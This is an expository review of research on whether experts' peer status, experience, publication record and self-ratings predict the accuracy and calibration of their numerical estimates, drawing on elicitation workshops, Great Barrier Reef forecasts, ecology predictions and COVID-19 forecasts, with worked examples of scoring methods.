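# Whether experts' status, seniority and publication record predict their calibration

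## What calibration is and how experts are usually chosen

Governments, companies and research bodies often need a number that nobody has measured, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea level or how many patients will stay disabled after an operation, so they ask experts. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting experts' estimates and uncertainty as numbers. Each expert gives a best guess and an interval, meaning a low and a high value with a stated probability that the truth lies between them. An expert is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often she is right. For example, about 80% of the intervals she gives with 80% confidence should contain the true value.

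Organisers have to choose a panel's members before any of them has answered a question, so they don't yet know who judges well and mostly go by reputation. In *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, Colson, Adhikari and colleagues (2015) recruited eight surgeons to estimate how often women remain disabled after surgery for obstetric fistula, an injury caused by obstructed labour. The surgeons were recognised in their field as leaders and trainers, each had performed more than 500 of these operations, and the first recruits nominated others. Choosing experts this way is typical. In *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 elicitation studies in health economics and found that organisers chose people for peer recognition, specialist knowledge or clinical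 experience, and research experience, often through colleagues' recommendations or at specialist conferences. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to running such exercises, describes the subject-matter experts who supply most of the judgements as people whom their peers typically regard as authorities.

Choosing experts by reputation makes sense if experts with better reputations also have better judgement. Researchers can test whether they do by asking experts of high and low standing questions with known answers, but they first need a way to measure both standing and judgement.

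### The markers of reputation

Status is how highly other experts regard someone. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured it with ratings. Workshop participants privately scored themselves and each other from 0 ("no expertise") to 10 ("highly expert"), based on how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's subject. A person's status was the average score they received from the others. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used nominations instead. They collected forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and asked participants to name three people they saw as experts and three "novices", who would not count as experts but might have some insight. Nomination is cruder than rating because it gives people a label instead of a score, and anyone who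 isn't named gets no label.

Seniority means years of relevant experience, or academic or professional rank. Publication record means a count of publications or citations, or an index built from them, such as the h-index. A person's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Studies differ in what they count. Burgman and colleagues used self-reported publication counts, which could include books, book chapters and official reports as well as peer-reviewed papers. They also scored formal qualifications, from 0 for no tertiary education to 7 for a relevant PhD.

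Self-rated expertise is an expert's estimate of how much she knows about the subject. A bare scale from 0 to 10 leaves people to decide what a 7 means, so Hemming and colleagues added descriptions to the numbers. A 0 meant that the expert had never heard of the topic, a 1 that she had read a report or news article about it, a 5 that she had some experience of it through work, study or a hobby, and a 10 that she regularly collected data, signed off reports or gave advice on it. They chose these descriptions partly to weaken the link between self-ratings and years of experience, which earlier work had found to be strong.

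The markers overlap a good deal. In the Burgman workshops, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In some of those workshops, most participants did not know one another and heard only a spoken introduction of about a minute from each person. Peer ratings made on that basis can reflect little beyond the career summary each person gave, so they are not independent evidence from years of experience and publications.

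### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

Good judgement under uncertainty has several parts, and an expert can have one without the others. Accuracy is how close an expert's best guess is to the true value, regardless of her stated confidence. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Informativeness is how narrow her intervals are. A narrower interval gives the reader more information but is more likely to miss the true value.

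An invented hydrologist estimates last year's flow in ten rivers before the official figures come out. The true flows turn out to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 15% away from her best guesses, an average error of 6.3%. If her 80% intervals extend 3.5% either side of each guess, three of the ten contain the true flow, and she is badly overconfident, because her intervals are too narrow for what she knows. If they extend 10% either side, eight of the ten contain it, and she is perfectly calibrated. If they extend 50% either side, all ten contain it, so she is underconfident, and her answers are of little use to anyone planning a dam. Her knowledge of the rivers and her average error are the same in all three cases, and only her stated uncertainty changes.

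A colleague whose guesses miss by five times as much as hers can also capture the true value eight times out of ten by giving intervals of 50% either side of his guess. He can be just as well calibrated as she is, even though he knows far less.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no forecasts, where calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

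Foster and Hart use the fact that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that got that forecast. The refinement term measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. For the forecaster who always says 50%, the calibration term is 0 and the refinement term is 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, has a calibration term of 1/16 and a refinement term of 0. He separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities, which anyone with his record can correct by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%.

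They conclude that one should test expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, partly because an older theorem shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run without knowing anything about the weather. They seem right to me about expertise, but calibration still matters.

A planner who receives an 80% interval from a stranger needs to know how well calibrated that person is to judge how far to trust it. Whether reputation predicts calibration is a narrower question than whether reputed experts are worth asking, because they could know more than other people even if they were no better calibrated.

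### Scoring an expert's intervals

The simplest score is the hit rate, the percentage of an expert's intervals that contain the truth. For 80% intervals, the target is 80%, not 100%. Hemming and colleagues let participants choose their own confidence level for each interval, because earlier work had found less overconfidence that way, and then scaled every interval proportionally to 80% confidence. If someone guessed 50 and gave 44 as the lower limit with 60% confidence, the distance of 6 became 6 × 80/60 = 8, and the lower limit moved to 42. Participants saw the adjusted intervals and could change them before the final round. Hemming and colleagues warn that very wide intervals can produce a high hit rate, so it has to be read alongside informativeness, which they measured as the average width of a person's intervals relative to the full range of everyone's answers.

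The hit rate also doesn't show where the truth falls inside an interval, or which side it falls on when it is outside. The classical model, Roger Cooke's elicitation method, uses more of the expert's answer. Experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert usually states three quantiles, which are the values she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% (her median) and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and if her quantiles are right, the bins should collect 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run.

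Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. Let N be the number of seed questions, s the share of true values that landed in a bin and p the share expected there. The statistic is

2N · Σ s ln(s/p),

with the sum running over the bins and an empty bin counting as zero. It is 0 when the observed shares equal the expected ones and grows as they move apart. The analyst compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins, here three. The resulting p-value is the expert's calibration score, and high is good. (Foster and Hart use the same name for their calibration term, for which 0 is perfect.)

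Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and 3, 2, 2 and 3 true values fall in the four bins. Each outer bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.538, and each inner bin 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about −0.162. The four terms add up to 0.751, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives about 15.0. With three degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.002. If this expert's quantiles were right, a result at least this far from expectation would occur in about two of every thousand sets of ten questions.

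| True values in the four bins | Inside the 5%–95% interval | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 9 of 10 | 13.9 | 0.003 |

The expert in the last row gave 90% intervals that contained the true value nine times out of ten, as they should, but her median was too low every time. Her calibration score is nearly as bad as that of the expert whose intervals missed six times out of ten. Studies that use different scores can therefore reach different conclusions about the same person.

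A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.8 is not evidence of a better judge than a score of 0.4 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). Only very low scores are informative, and they are common. Of the 530 experts in the panels that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, about three-quarters would fail at the conventional 5% level, although experts go through a credentialing process before they join such panels. Credentials good enough for a place on a panel therefore don't guarantee calibration, but this figure alone doesn't show whether the most eminent panel members did better than the rest.

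Low scores may also be misleading because the chi-square comparison assumes many independent seed questions. When Calleo simulated calibrated experts answering ten unrelated questions, 2.9% of them scored below 0.05, fewer than the nominal 5%. With ten strongly related questions, 14.3% did. For example, if the hydrologist's ten rivers all drain the same region and the year was unusually wet, the true flows fall in her upper bins together, and she scores as though she had made ten separate mistakes.

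The classical model measures informativeness by comparing each expert's distribution with an even spread over the whole range of plausible answers. Doubling the informativeness score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval. In performance weighting, an expert's weight in the panel's combined answer is proportional to the product of her calibration and informativeness scores, and it drops to zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. Equal weighting gives every expert the same weight. As Cooke and colleagues note, neither score rewards medians for being close to the truth, so a high weight doesn't show that an expert's medians are accurate.

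### Knowing a subject and putting it into probabilities

In 1968 Winkler and Murphy proposed two standards for judging a meteorologist's probabilities, one substantive and one normative, which later writers adapted into two kinds of expertise. Substantive expertise is knowledge of the subject, and normative expertise is the ability to express that knowledge and its limits in numbers and probabilities. The hydrologist with her 3.5% margins had plenty of substantive expertise but little normative expertise. Hemming and colleagues add adaptive expertise, the ability to apply knowledge in unfamiliar circumstances, and consider all three essential to judgement under uncertainty.

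The organisers of several of the health studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed acknowledged that clinicians may have few quantitative skills, and planned the training and the form of the questions accordingly. The usual advice is still to recruit people for their knowledge of the subject. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and recommend people with substantive knowledge of the quantities in question over people with training in probability and statistics. This is defensible, since a short training session can teach someone what a 5% quantile is but not how to perform surgery, though it assumes that the training works.

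The fistula panel shows how much the two abilities can differ. Colson and colleagues wrote their ten seed questions about the epidemiology of fistula. They say they wanted the people best able to think about average outcomes and the uncertainty around them, rather than the most skilled surgeon. A surgeon who has done five hundred operations has learned a great deal about repairing a fistula, but less about what share of patients are incontinent long afterwards, because many patients live far from the clinic and are hard to follow up.

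Status, seniority, publications and self-ratings are mainly evidence of substantive expertise. Colleagues read each other's papers and hear each other's talks, but they seldom see anyone's 80% intervals checked against the facts. These markers may also track normative expertise, since long practice may teach people the limits of their knowledge. But they could instead predict worse calibration. If confidence grows faster with experience than knowledge does, a senior expert's intervals will shrink more than her errors, and she will be more accurate than her juniors but worse calibrated.

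### The social expectation hypothesis

Burgman and colleagues use the term "social expectation hypothesis" for the belief behind the usual way of choosing experts, which is that more highly regarded and more experienced experts give better advice. They say it predicts strong correlations between experts' self-ratings and their peer ratings, between peer ratings and experience, publications and qualifications, and between peer ratings and actual performance. Only the last correlation bears on whether the organiser's method works, because the others could hold perfectly in a field where everyone agrees on who the best people are and everyone is mistaken.

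In their own workshops, they measured performance as the accuracy of best guesses and found only weak correlations with peer ratings. For calibration, the hypothesis must instead be that experts with higher status, longer experience, more publications or higher self-ratings have hit rates closer to the target, or fewer very low calibration scores. Evidence about accuracy does not settle whether this is true, as the hydrologist's unchanging 6.3% shows.

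The hypothesis is plausible. Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do, and that judgement has improved with experience in physics and weather forecasting. Experience gives people practice at calibration when feedback is quick and unambiguous. Weather forecasters, for example, state a probability and see within days whether it rained. A surgeon whose patients go home to remote villages gets very little such feedback, however many operations she has performed.

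## Six workshops that compared peer ratings with accuracy

Burgman and colleagues tested the social expectation hypothesis on 123 life scientists in 2010. They ran six workshops of 13 to 25 people in Australia and New Zealand for specialists in fields such as biosecurity, frog biology, public health and weeds. They say no earlier study had compared experts' actual performance and credentials with what the experts and their peers expected.

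Every workshop included both beginners and veterans, with relevant experience ranging from zero to at least 37 years. The least-published participants had zero or one publication, while the most-published had 45 among the frog biologists and 270 in one of the biosecurity groups. This variety makes the test fairer, because a panel of people with equally long careers couldn't show whether experience makes a difference.

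### How the workshops ran

Participants filled in a survey about their training, experience and publications, then briefly introduced themselves to the group. After the introductions, they rated themselves and each other. Nobody had answered a test question yet, so the ratings could not reflect the results.

Each group then answered five to ten factual questions from its own field. The organisers took the correct answers from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulatory databases, and one participant, usually the person who had arranged the meeting, checked that the questions were reasonable. For each quantity, participants gave the lowest realistic value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay between their lowest and highest.

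They worked alone in this first round. Afterwards the organisers displayed everyone's answers, and a facilitator led a discussion in which people clarified the questions, shared information and challenged one another's reasoning. Each person then gave a second, private answer. In two workshops, half of the participants saw the other answers without discussing them, but leaving them out of the analysis made no important difference to the results.

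### Measuring error

Errors on different questions are hard to average, because one answer may be a percentage and another a count of animals. Burgman and colleagues therefore rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value in the group's answers and 1 the highest, with the true value included among them. If r is a person's rescaled best guess and x the rescaled truth, the error on that question is

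|log₁₀((x + 1)/(r + 1))|.

A person's average log-ratio error is the average of these errors over all the questions. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible error on a question is log₁₀(2), or about 0.30.

Suppose a pond holds 60 frogs and five ecologists guess 20, 30, 40, 50 and 120. On the rescaled range, the truth becomes 0.4 and the guess of 50 becomes 0.3, so that guess has an error of log₁₀(1.4/1.3), or about 0.03. The guesses of 20 and 120 both have errors of about 0.15.

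The cap of 0.30 keeps one wild guess from dominating a person's average, as Burgman and colleagues intended. But a wild guess also affects everyone else's score. If the fifth ecologist had guessed 1,020 frogs, the error would drop from 0.15 to 0.02 for the guess of 20 and to 0.004 for the guess of 50. The question would then hardly separate the other four people.

Burgman and colleagues also write that a guess ten times too high counts as heavily as one ten times too low. That is true of an ordinary log ratio, but not after the rescaling. If the truth is 10 and the group's guesses run from 1 to 100, the guess of 1 has an error of 0.04 and the guess of 100 an error of 0.26, about seven times as much. These quirks make the scores a rougher measure of who knew most, though there is no obvious reason they should help or harm the more eminent participants.

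### Whom the experts rated highly

The table gives the correlation of peer ratings with each of the other markers.

| Workshop | Years of experience | Publications | Qualifications | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 2. Biosecurity | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 3. Frog biology | 0.51 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 4. Public health | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
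| 5. Risk analysis and biosecurity | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Peer ratings had a statistically significant correlation with years of experience in all six workshops, but with publications and qualifications in only two. Burgman and colleagues describe the correlations with all three as generally strong, which is right only for experience. They explain the weak correlations with qualifications in workshops 2 and 3 by noting that everyone there had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so participants differed little on that measure. Overall, participants gave high ratings mainly to people with long careers.

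Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed much more closely. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did, and the gap was smaller among the older and better-credentialed participants. In workshops 1 and 5, where people had only the one-minute introductions to judge by, the correlations between the two ratings were still 0.68 and 0.85.

Self-ratings and peer ratings probably agreed because everyone was judging the same short career summary. If they had agreed because people know how good they are and others can tell within a minute, the ratings should have matched accuracy closely, and they didn't. Asking experts to rate themselves produces nearly the same ranking as asking their colleagues, so an organiser gains little by collecting both.

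### Peer ratings and accuracy

The next table gives the correlation between peer ratings and error. A negative correlation means that people with higher peer ratings tended to make smaller errors.

| Workshop | People | Questions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | −0.391 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 0.215 | −0.009 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 0.190 | −0.470 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | −0.360 | −0.148 |
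| 5 | 20 | 6 | −0.305 | −0.441 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | −0.367 | −0.332 |

The total is 117 people because this analysis included only 14 of the 20 weed ecologists. None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues call them consistently weak and conclude that peer status cannot identify the accurate people in a group.

By the paper's own scoring, the 0.190 for workshop 3 means that people with better reputations had larger errors before the discussion. They had smaller errors afterwards, when several of the most experienced participants improved a great deal. The paper's text has this backwards in one place, where it says that a better reputation went with better performance before the discussion and worse performance after it.

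The first round is the cleaner test of what each person knew, because by the second round everyone had seen the other answers and most had heard the reasons for them. The individual correlations are also unstable. When the same 21 people in workshop 1 answered the same ten questions a second time, a moderate advantage for high-status people became a slight disadvantage.

### Pooling the six workshops

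Four of the six first-round correlations favour high-status people by similar amounts. The calculation below combines the workshops into one estimate, using Burgman and colleagues' published numbers, but is not part of their paper.

Correlations from groups of different sizes should not simply be averaged, because a correlation from 13 people is much less reliable than one from 25. The standard remedy is Fisher's transformation, which converts each correlation r into

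z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people, so each workshop gets a weight of n − 3. For workshop 1, r = −0.391 gives z = −0.413, with a weight of 18. The six weights total 99, and the weighted average of z is −0.190. Converting back gives a correlation of −0.19, or 0.19 in favour of status, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.37. The second round gives 0.18, with almost the same interval, but the same people answered the same questions in both rounds, so this is not independent confirmation.

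This calculation assumes that the real correlation was the same in every workshop. If it was, differences between the six results at least as large as these would arise by chance about one time in five. Allowing the real correlation to vary between workshops leaves the estimate at 0.19 but widens the interval, which then runs from −0.05 to 0.40.

A weak but real relation could still produce six non-significant results, because the workshops were small. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in a group of 25 and about 0.55 in a group of 13. If the real correlation were 0.19, most workshops of this size would miss the threshold. In the second round, workshop 5 had a correlation of 0.441, just below its threshold of about 0.444. Taken alone, workshop 4's first-round result is compatible with anything from no relation to a correlation of 0.66, with higher-status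 experts being more accurate.

A correlation of 0.19 is too small to help much in choosing between two people. If status and accuracy are both roughly normally distributed, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen participants would be more accurate about 56% of the time. At the top of the interval, 0.37, the figure would be about 62%. The relation between status and underlying knowledge could be somewhat stronger than this, because errors averaged over only five to ten questions are noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

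Under the social expectation hypothesis, status should correlate strongly with performance, and the pooled result counts against that. If status had no relation to accuracy, a pooled correlation at least this far from zero would arise about 6% of the time, so the workshops are consistent with either a weak relation or none.

### Calibration, experience and publications

Burgman and colleagues scored only the best guesses. They also collected an interval and a confidence level for every answer, which is enough to calculate hit rates, but they published no comparison of status with calibration.

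The evidence on experience and publications has a similar gap. The paper concludes that "publication record and years of experience are unreliable predictors of accuracy", but it reports no correlation between either of them and accuracy. It shows only that years of experience correlate with peer ratings, and that peer ratings correlate weakly with accuracy. Pooled in the same way as before, the correlation between experience and peer ratings is about 0.62, and the correlation between peer ratings and accuracy is 0.19. Given these two figures, the correlation between experience and accuracy could mathematically be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.9. The extremes are implausible, and the conclusion may well be correct, but the published tables don't establish it.

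Later accounts stated the claim more strongly. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, cites the workshops as finding that nobody can predict which conservation experts will be reliable. In Cambridge University Press' *harnessing the power of experts* (2015), Burgman says that experience, publications and status "are no guide to a person's ability to predict or judge an unknown fact". That would be too strong as a summary of the workshops, but he was describing a five-year forecasting experiment with the US intelligence service, so his statement does not rest on the workshops alone.

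### The top-rated person and the group average

Burgman and colleagues compared the group's average answer in each workshop with that of the most highly rated person, whom organisers might pick if they needed only one adviser. The average did about as well or better in nearly every workshop. The exception was workshop 5, where the top-rated person was the second most accurate individual and slightly beat the average.

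This comparison favours the group, because it uses the top-rated person's answers from before the discussion and the group's average from after it. Average accuracy improved substantially after the discussion in all six workshops, so part of the group's advantage may come from the discussion. Comparing both sets of answers from the same round would separate the two effects.

Averaging also helps for a reason unrelated to status, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If three people guess 40, 60 and 110 and the truth is 70, they miss by about 27 on average, but their average guess is exactly right. The absolute error of an average guess can never be larger than the average of the individual absolute errors. A top-rated person who was better than most of her colleagues could therefore still be less accurate than the group's average. The result is good evidence for averaging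 everyone's answers when the whole group can be consulted. It is much weaker evidence on whether someone who can consult only one adviser should ignore reputation, and the pooled correlation suggests that reputation would help such a person slightly, if at all.

### Testing experts and widening the panel

Burgman and colleagues recommend selecting panels formally and transparently, looking beyond the traditional markers, and making structured elicitation, testing and feedback professional standards. They argue that testing is the only way to identify the accurate people, and report that each workshop had at least one participant who was consistently fairly accurate. But a test is useful for choosing experts only if people who do well on some questions also do well on others, and Burgman and colleagues published no figures showing this. Better support came later from a forecasting tournament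 run by a US intelligence research agency. According to the practical guide, the tournament began testing the IDEA protocol, which developed from the workshop procedure, in 2011, and past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable forecasters.

Test scores can also be weak predictors of accuracy. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, predicted whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Their scores on a quiz about statistics and earlier replication research correlated at 0.34 with the accuracy of their predictions before discussion, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Practice forecasts might have predicted accuracy better than this quiz, which tested background knowledge.

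Burgman and colleagues answer several practical objections to testing. They think the people who need the estimates should set the tests, with questions like those the experts will face in the real task. The correct answers can come from unpublished data, earlier case studies or other existing measurements. Experts may resent being tested, but only one of the 124 workshop participants refused to let the researchers use their responses. Burgman and colleagues caution that people in other cultures and disciplines may react differently.

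A companion review, *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment* (Burgman, Carr and colleagues, 2011), argues for drawing on a wider range of people, because the usual criteria exclude some with useful knowledge, such as local residents, and because high status can discourage others from questioning an expert who is wrong. It describes the relicensing of a hydroelectric plant in British Columbia, where planners combined technical expertise with the knowledge of residents and members of an Aboriginal community to work out how the river would respond to changes in flow. The review does not dismiss subject knowledge, but it warns that experts easily stray outside their specialty, where they do no better than lay people.

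The review also recommends training and feedback, but improvement is usually slow and takes many similar assessments, and overconfidence can persist through repeated exercises. For some subjects, feedback is barely available. The review's example is the social, environmental and health effects of an emerging technology such as nanotechnology, where there are few clear parallels and nobody will know for decades whose predictions were right.

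## Panels that scored experts' uncertainty intervals

Burgman and colleagues compared experts' status with the accuracy of their best guesses, so their work doesn't show whether highly regarded experts give better intervals. Other researchers have counted how often experts' intervals contain the true value, and a few have compared those counts with the experts' credentials. The most detailed comparison uses forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef.

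### Forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef

In February 2016, Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people to forecast 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, the commercial catch of coral trout and the air temperature on Hamilton Island. Seventy-six people responded, including university researchers, government staff and consultants. The organisers later dropped a question about turtle strandings because the recording methods had changed, leaving 13 quantities.

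As in the Burgman workshops, participants answered once before and once after a discussion, here in small groups. Hemming and colleagues used the answers from before the discussion to compare people with different backgrounds. The typical participant's 80% intervals contained the true value on 9 of the 13 questions (69%), so the panel was somewhat overconfident.

People with different titles, ages, nationalities and employers showed no clear difference in calibration, accuracy or informativeness. How they came to join the study and whether anyone had previously asked them for expert advice on the reef also made no clear difference.

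Some of these groupings are poor measures of reputation. "Prof. or Dr." covered 41 people and put professors together with people who had just finished a doctorate. The other two title groups, "Mr." and "Miss, Mrs or Ms", separated people by gender, not rank. Age is a closer measure of seniority. Earlier requests for advice are probably the best measure of reputation on the list, because they show whom organisations had chosen to consult. Fifty-five participants had received such requests and 21 had not.

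Thirteen questions are too few to measure one person's calibration well. A perfectly calibrated person answering 13 unrelated questions would still capture 8 or fewer of the true values about one time in ten. Comparing groups averages out much of this noise. Hemming and colleagues treated two medians as clearly different if the approximate 95% ranges around them did not overlap. For groups of nearly 40 people, these ranges extended 0.04 to 0.06 either side of the median, so a difference of about 0.1, or slightly more than one question in 13, would have counted as clear. The comparison would therefore probably have detected a large advantage for people with a history of advising, but it could easily have missed a small one.

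### Publications, experience and self-ratings on the reef panel

Having published was the only credential associated with better calibration. The 54 people who had published at least one technical report or peer-reviewed paper had a median hit rate 0.154 higher than the 22 who had published nothing. Hemming and colleagues describe this difference as one additional true value captured, but over 13 questions it amounts to two. They found no relationship between the number of publications and calibration.

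These two results are compatible. Having at least one publication distinguishes people who have done and written up research from those who have not, while the number of publications distinguishes prominent researchers from less prominent ones, which is closer to how organisers use a publication record. The finding that published scientists are likely to be better calibrated than unpublished colleagues doesn't help someone choose between two published scientists. It may also be due to chance, because Hemming and colleagues compared participants on at least nine characteristics and three scores and reported no correction for multiple comparisons.

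The researchers tested whether years of experience and self-ratings predicted accuracy, but not whether they predicted calibration. They divided the questions into five subjects and compared each person's error in a subject with their experience and self-rating in it. The correlations between self-rating and error ran from −0.01 to −0.17, so people who rated themselves higher were slightly more accurate, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. With 76 people, a correlation of −0.17 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.38 to 0.06.

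The test was also noisy. Two of the five subjects had only one question each, and the only question about coral reefs was ambiguous, so participants seem to have read it in different ways. An expert who misread it would have a large error however much she knew. The reef study is therefore weak evidence that experience and self-ratings don't predict accuracy, and no evidence about whether they predict calibration.

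### Nominated experts, novices and gender

The study also compared 13 people whose peers had named them as experts with 6 whose peers had named them as novices. The novices may have been slightly more overconfident and less accurate, but the two groups overlapped a great deal, and Hemming and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. With groups this small, a difference would have been clear only if the medians were about 0.2 apart, or nearly three questions in 13, so the comparison can't show that nomination is useless.

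Hemming and colleagues add that the most accurate and best-calibrated people had joined without being nominated. But 57 of the 76 participants had not been nominated, so the best participant would be one of them three times out of four even if nominations had no connection with performance.

The largest difference in the study was between men and women. The median hit rate was 61% for men and 81% for women, against a target of 80%. Women's intervals were wider by about 5% of the full range of everyone's answers; a typical interval covered 20% of that range. Women's best guesses were also slightly closer to the truth, so wider intervals were not the only reason for their higher hit rate. The comparison did not adjust for specialism or other differences between the men and women that may have affected their answers.

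Participants nominated men as experts 85 times and women 37 times, but they nominated men and women as novices almost equally often, 37 and 31 times. Hemming and colleagues had no figures for the share of men in marine ecology, so they could not say whether the nominations reflected bias or the make-up of the field. The nominated experts seemed, if anything, less overconfident than the nominated novices, although the researchers mention the theory that confidence itself earns people status.

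If an organiser had filled a panel in proportion to the expert nominations, about 70% of its members would have been men. If we treat the two medians as rough averages, that panel's hit rate would have been about 67%, compared with 71% for a panel with equal numbers of men and women. So even if the gender difference is real and general, the skew in nominations would only modestly worsen a panel's calibration.

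*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, a later paper by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues on the same forecasts, reports that some individuals beat the group's average but could not have been identified by credentials or demographic data. This claim goes further than the original results, which included differences by publication and gender and did not test every credential against calibration. Because the paper uses the same people and questions, it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

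### Ecologists predicting unpublished results

In *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*, McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012) tested experience, publications and self-ratings together, and scored experts' intervals as well as their best guesses. They gave experts in four subfields of ecology the introduction and methods sections of papers that journals had accepted but not yet published. The experts then predicted the results, giving a best guess and an interval for each.

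This is a good test of judgement because the experts could not look up the answers and the questions came from ordinary research in their own fields. The experts were overconfident, as their 80% intervals contained the observed value only 49–65% of the time.

McBride and colleagues found no consistent relationship between performance and years of experience, publication record or self-assessed expertise. Weak relationships could still exist, since a small real correlation would appear in some groups of experts and not in others. But the finding is evidence against a strong, general link between these credentials and calibration, and it agrees with the reef result on the number of publications.

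For one of the case studies, McBride and colleagues also asked students. The students' best guesses were less accurate on average than the experts', but their 80% intervals contained the truth 76% of the time, close to the ideal 80%. The students presumably gave intervals wide enough to allow for their larger errors. This would happen if confidence grew faster than knowledge as people gained expertise, but one case study is not enough to show that the pattern is common.

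McBride and colleagues also report that the best students outperformed the worst experts. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because the best members of one group usually beat the worst members of another unless the groups hardly overlap.

### Experts and the public in the pandemic

A much larger comparison gave the opposite result. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public four questions about the state of the COVID-19 pandemic at the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts, recruited through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Everyone gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

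A well-calibrated person would capture three of the four answers on average. The median expert captured two, and the median member of the public captured none. Some members of the public found the instructions hard to follow, so Recchia and colleagues mainly compared the experts with people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The median for this group was also zero. The table compares this group's forecasts with the experts'.

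| Question | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Numerate public's median guess | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Numerate public's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 57% | 27% |

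The experts did better on every question, though they were still badly overconfident. On infections and fatality rates, much of their advantage probably came from knowing more about the subject. Someone who guesses 800,000 infections needs a range that extends to eight times that number to include the actual figure, and few people who believe their guess will give a range that wide.

The question about deaths is more revealing because the two groups' median guesses were close, at 30,000 and 25,000, and both were far too low, yet the experts' ranges contained the outcome more than twice as often. The experts probably gave wider ranges, or at least ranges with higher upper limits, because they had a better idea of how wrong they could be. Most of them were statisticians or mathematical modellers, who work with uncertainty, so they probably had unusually high normative expertise.

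The four questions overlap, so these scores are less reliable than scores from four separate forecasts would be. Recchia and colleagues estimated the true number of UK infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, and they used the same rate as the answer to the last question. If that estimate was wrong, two of the four answers were also wrong. This problem affects both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, but it makes the experts' exact degree of overconfidence uncertain.

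McBride's students were better calibrated than the experts, while the British public was much worse. One likely reason is that the students had read each paper's introduction and methods, and knew enough ecology to see what size of result was plausible. Many members of the public did not know whether to think in hundreds of thousands of infections or in millions. People need a certain amount of knowledge to see how large their errors could be, but more knowledge beyond that point may not improve their calibration.

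Differences among experts matter more to someone choosing a panel than the difference between experts and the public. An organiser who wants forecasts of an epidemic will usually be choosing between epidemiologists, and the fact that epidemiologists as a group do better than the public doesn't help her decide which of them to invite.

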